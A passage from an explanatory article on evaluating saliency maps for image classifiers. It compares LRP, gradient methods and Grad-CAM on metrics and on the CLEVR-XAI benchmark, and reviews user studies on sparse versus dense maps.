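The second map is the correct one. The first is sparser and misses half of the object, but it has the same mass accuracy because mass accuracy penalises credit outside the mask and not gaps inside it. The third map has a lower mass accuracy than the first (0.8 against 1.0), even though it credits both pixels that matter and the first credits only one. The third map does better than the first on both rank accuracy and pixel-flipping.

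Pixel-flipping uses the scores only to decide the order in which pixels are removed, so changes that preserve this order don't affect the result. For instance, squaring the third map's scores raises its mass accuracy from 0.8 to 0.94 and its Gini index from 0.3 to 0.44, but its pixel-flipping result stays at 0.3. Mass accuracy depends on the size of the scores, so many faint background scores can together lower it. If 500 object pixels score 10 each and 50,000 background pixels score 0.1 each, mass accuracy is 0.5, while rank accuracy is 1.0.

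Pixel-flipping penalizes a sparse map for its ties at zero, and the penalty grows if the evidence is redundant. If either object pixel alone were enough for the full class score of 1, the first map's average would be 0.6 and the third's 0.4. Insertion, the reverse test, would not separate these two maps, because inserting the top-ranked pixel from either map would restore the full score.

The size of the object also matters. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) studied ten metrics on satellite and aerial pictures, where a class such as farmland can cover most of the scene. It found sparsity and localization measures unreliable for such classes, which their formulas explain. If farmland fills 80% of a picture and every part of it matters equally, the correct map has a Gini index of only 0.2, while a map that credits a random 1% of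 the pixels scores 0.99. Mass accuracy has the opposite fault, because a map with equal credit everywhere already scores 0.8.

### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a network should rely on in an ordinary photograph. CLEVR-XAI makes the relevant pixels easier to identify by using computer-generated scenes of coloured balls, blocks and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The network answers questions such as "What is the material of the large ball?", so a good map should mark the ball and leave out the other objects.

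The benchmark has 10,000 pictures with 3 to 10 objects each. It includes 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex questions that may involve counting or comparing several objects. Arras and colleagues used a Relation Network, in which four convolutional layers process the picture and a recurrent network processes the question. Fully connected layers then combine their outputs and choose one of 28 answers. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

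Of the several ways of applying LRP that were compared, the best used the z-plus rule in all hidden layers, with positive biases counted in the denominator, and the box rule at the pixels. A composite that switched to the epsilon rule for the last three layers did equally well or slightly worse. Extending the epsilon rule to all the fully connected layers consistently lowered the scores, and using it everywhere gave very poor maps. This fits the weak result of gradient times input, which the epsilon rule closely resembles when ε is small.

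For simple questions that the network answered correctly, the average scores were:

| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, z-plus with box rule | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
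| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The target object covers about 2.6% of the picture on average, so a map that spread credit evenly would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03. Even Grad-CAM scored above that baseline, and most of the credit in LRP's maps fell on the target object. On complex questions that did not involve counting, LRP's mass accuracy was still 0.82 with the strictest mask, compared with 0.67 for Integrated Gradients.

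Z-plus is a fairly dense rule, yet its maps concentrated on one object, probably because the network had already used the question to select that object. A dense rule can therefore produce a sparse map if the network is selective. The benchmark did not test the argmax rule or pruned LRP, so its results cannot establish whether a sparser rule would have done even better.

The ranking also differs from the one on Pascal VOC photographs, where z-plus did much worse than composites. In that test, the same activations were used to explain several classes, so the propagation rule had to separate the classes. In CLEVR-XAI, a different question produces different activations, which makes the rule's task easier.

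The scores are better than a user could expect in practice, because a user without masks can't tell which settings are best. Arras and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on the same simple questions they used to compare the methods, then kept those settings for the complex questions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the mean colour as its reference but only 0.27 with a black one. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower in mass accuracy with its inventors' recommended settings.

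The benchmark also tested each method with ten ways of merging the red, green and blue scores into one, and used the best. For mass accuracy, the best ways squared the scores first, which gives high scores a larger share of the total, as in the four-pixel example. The 0.85 for LRP is therefore a share of squared relevance, not of the relevance that the rule conserves. Squaring also makes negative scores positive, so a map can't score higher on the benchmark by distinguishing evidence for an answer from evidence against it. LRP also came first on rank accuracy, which does not depend on squaring in this way.

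### Does the benchmark clear LRP of being unfaithful?

Sixt and colleagues argued that z-plus maps cannot explain a network's decision because they hardly depend on its upper layers. Arras and colleagues replied that LRP found the right objects in their 12-layer network, and suggested that the problem may matter mainly in much deeper ones. This defence is weak, because Sixt and colleagues observed the convergence in a six-layer network.

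The benchmark refutes the broadest version of the charge, that LRP's maps reflect nothing of what the network does with the question. If LRP had merely highlighted every object in proportion to its area, only about 16% of its credit would have gone to the target. The evidence is stronger for questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy on those questions was 0.87.

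Arras and colleagues did not test the narrower criticism, which concerns what happens when only the explained answer changes and the picture, question and activations stay the same. They always explained the answer that the network gave, and did not compare the maps for "metal" and "rubber" after the same question about a ball. Even in that comparison, both maps should mark the ball, so a measure of localization could not distinguish a map that explains the choice between the two materials from one that only marks the region the network used.

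CLEVR-XAI therefore supports using z-plus to find the object that a network used, but not to find out why it scored one answer above another. Its results also conflict with the randomization check, which Guided Backprop fails and Grad-CAM passes. Arras and colleagues suspect that the check is too far removed from the prediction task. The two tests can also disagree because a map can change greatly when the network's weights are randomized and still locate objects badly.

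The masks may not cover everything the network uses, because they leave out shadows, which might help it recognise a shape. Arras and colleagues had good reason to exclude wrong answers from the comparison. In one example, the question was about a yellow ball but the network apparently relied on a brown cylinder. Every method scored zero, even though a map that marked the cylinder was probably right about what the network used.

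### What people do with the maps

Many papers assume that people find sparse maps easier to use. Suwal and colleagues, for example, describe sparser explanations as more comprehensible, and *Explaining What Machines See* links sparsity to a lower mental load. These assumptions are plausible, but a Gini index can't confirm them because it measures only how sparse a map is.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, put the question to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. They made plain gradient maps for three versions of a classifier. One had ordinary training. Another had adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the network and tends to make gradient maps sparser. The third combined adversarial training with a layer that blurs the network's internal activations slightly. Participants rated maps for small pictures of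 clothes (FMNIST) and of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) from 1 to 5, without knowing which version had produced them:

| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index, FMNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Gini index, CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Gives enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
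| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Participants preferred both kinds of sparse map to the noisy original. They chose the smoothed sparse maps more than twice as often as the unsmoothed ones, although the two kinds have almost the same Gini index. They described the unsmoothed maps as "sharper but incomplete" and complained of missing structure around the object. They seem to have wanted a map without noise that still showed the whole object, and the Gini index measures only part of that.

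The trust ratings call for some caution. Participants placed more trust in the smoothed classifier than in the ordinary one, although it was less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures (80.8% versus 90.9%). The smoothed classifier did resist deliberate attacks far better. The maps also came from three different networks, so the study doesn't show which of two maps of the same network people would prefer.

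Preferring a map is different from using it for a task. Adebayo and colleagues asked participants in their study of faulty classifiers to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures with the classifier's predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The maps came from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. The median ratings for these methods were, in that order, 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that had learned to rely on backgrounds.

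Most participants noticed that the maps of this second classifier marked unexpected parts of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected the other faulty classifiers more firmly, mainly because those gave wrong answers. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely more on maps in tasks where they can't judge the answers. The study did not test LRP or compare sparse with dense maps, so it is evidence only about how people use maps in general.

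A larger study, *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021), did test a sparse LRP rule. It showed 133 people short videos of agents playing Pacman. Each participant saw either typical scenes or scenes that the agent rated as important, with or without green argmax maps laid over them. Participants then described the agents' strategies, picked the objects that most affected each agent's play, and chose the better player from pairs of agents.

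Seeing important scenes clearly helped participants, but adding the maps made no significant difference in any task. The difference came closest to significance when participants chose the better player from typical scenes, where those with maps were right 65% of the time and those without 54% (p = 0.06). Participants with maps also wrote somewhat better descriptions of the strategies (p = 0.09), mainly because more of them noticed that the agents attended to the area around Pacman. Fewer than a third of the reasons participants gave for their answers mentioned the green highlighting.

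The result weakens the case that selecting a few causes makes a map useful to ordinary readers. However, every map in the study was sparse, so dense ones might have done better or worse. The format may also have affected the result, since the highlights moved with the video and some participants found them hard to follow. The researchers cite earlier studies of image classifiers in which static maps helped people predict the classifier's answers, though participants were right only about 60% of the time.

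Some people in the pilot studies commented that an agent seemed better when its attention covered more of the screen, because it seemed to consider more information. The researchers thought the agent had not yet learned what was important. Readers can therefore mistake the spread of a map for a quality of the agent, when the spread also depends on the propagation rule. For example, an argmax map would look focused even for an agent that used the whole screen.

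A fair comparison would show people maps of the same network and control how much of the picture each map reveals. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) controls the amount revealed in its user study, where participants classify a picture from the parts that a map ranks highest. Its method marks a connected region, and each competing map reveals its top pixels until they cover the same area, so a denser map can't score higher simply by showing more of the picture. The test still measures what people can recognise, which may not be what the network used. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, warn that user studies alone may only measure how convincing a map looks, and they recommend adding computational tests. Those tests have weaknesses too, since results can change with how the test hides pixels.

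### When a sparse map is better, and when a dense one is

The main argument for sparse maps is that they reduce noise, which matters most in data such as DNA sequences, where readers can't recognise the noise themselves. A sparse map also gives a short list of features to test by changing them, which is useful if each test is expensive.

This argument holds only if the omitted scores are mostly noise. One check is to keep the credited pixels, cover everything else and see whether the class score stays high. If it does, the credited pixels contain enough evidence for the class, though perhaps not all of it. The opposite check is to cover only the credited pixels. If the score hardly falls, the other pixels contain evidence that the sparse map omits.

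Such redundant evidence is the best reason to prefer a dense map. Klotz and colleagues show an aerial picture of farmland in which covering part of the fields with a black rectangle raised the classifier's certainty from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the picture black, certainty was still 0.38. No single patch of field was necessary, so a map that picked out one patch would wrongly suggest that the classifier depended on it. The classifier had not been trained on pictures with black rectangles, so the black areas themselves may have affected it. This is a reason to repeat such checks with other fillings, such as a blur.

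Dense maps are also safer for finding unexpected faults. A sparse map reveals a fault like the horse classifier's reliance on a copyright tag only if the faulty feature ranks near the top. Someone checking a classifier before release should therefore look at more than the top few regions, though these may be enough to find the main reason for one answer.

Opposing evidence can be a third reason to prefer a dense map, but only if the rule keeps negative scores, which some sparse methods also do. If three features contribute 3, 2 and −4 to a class score of 1, a map that keeps only the largest contribution, 3, makes a close decision look clear. Z-plus would leave out the third feature even though its map is dense, while pruned LRP can keep it in a sparse map.
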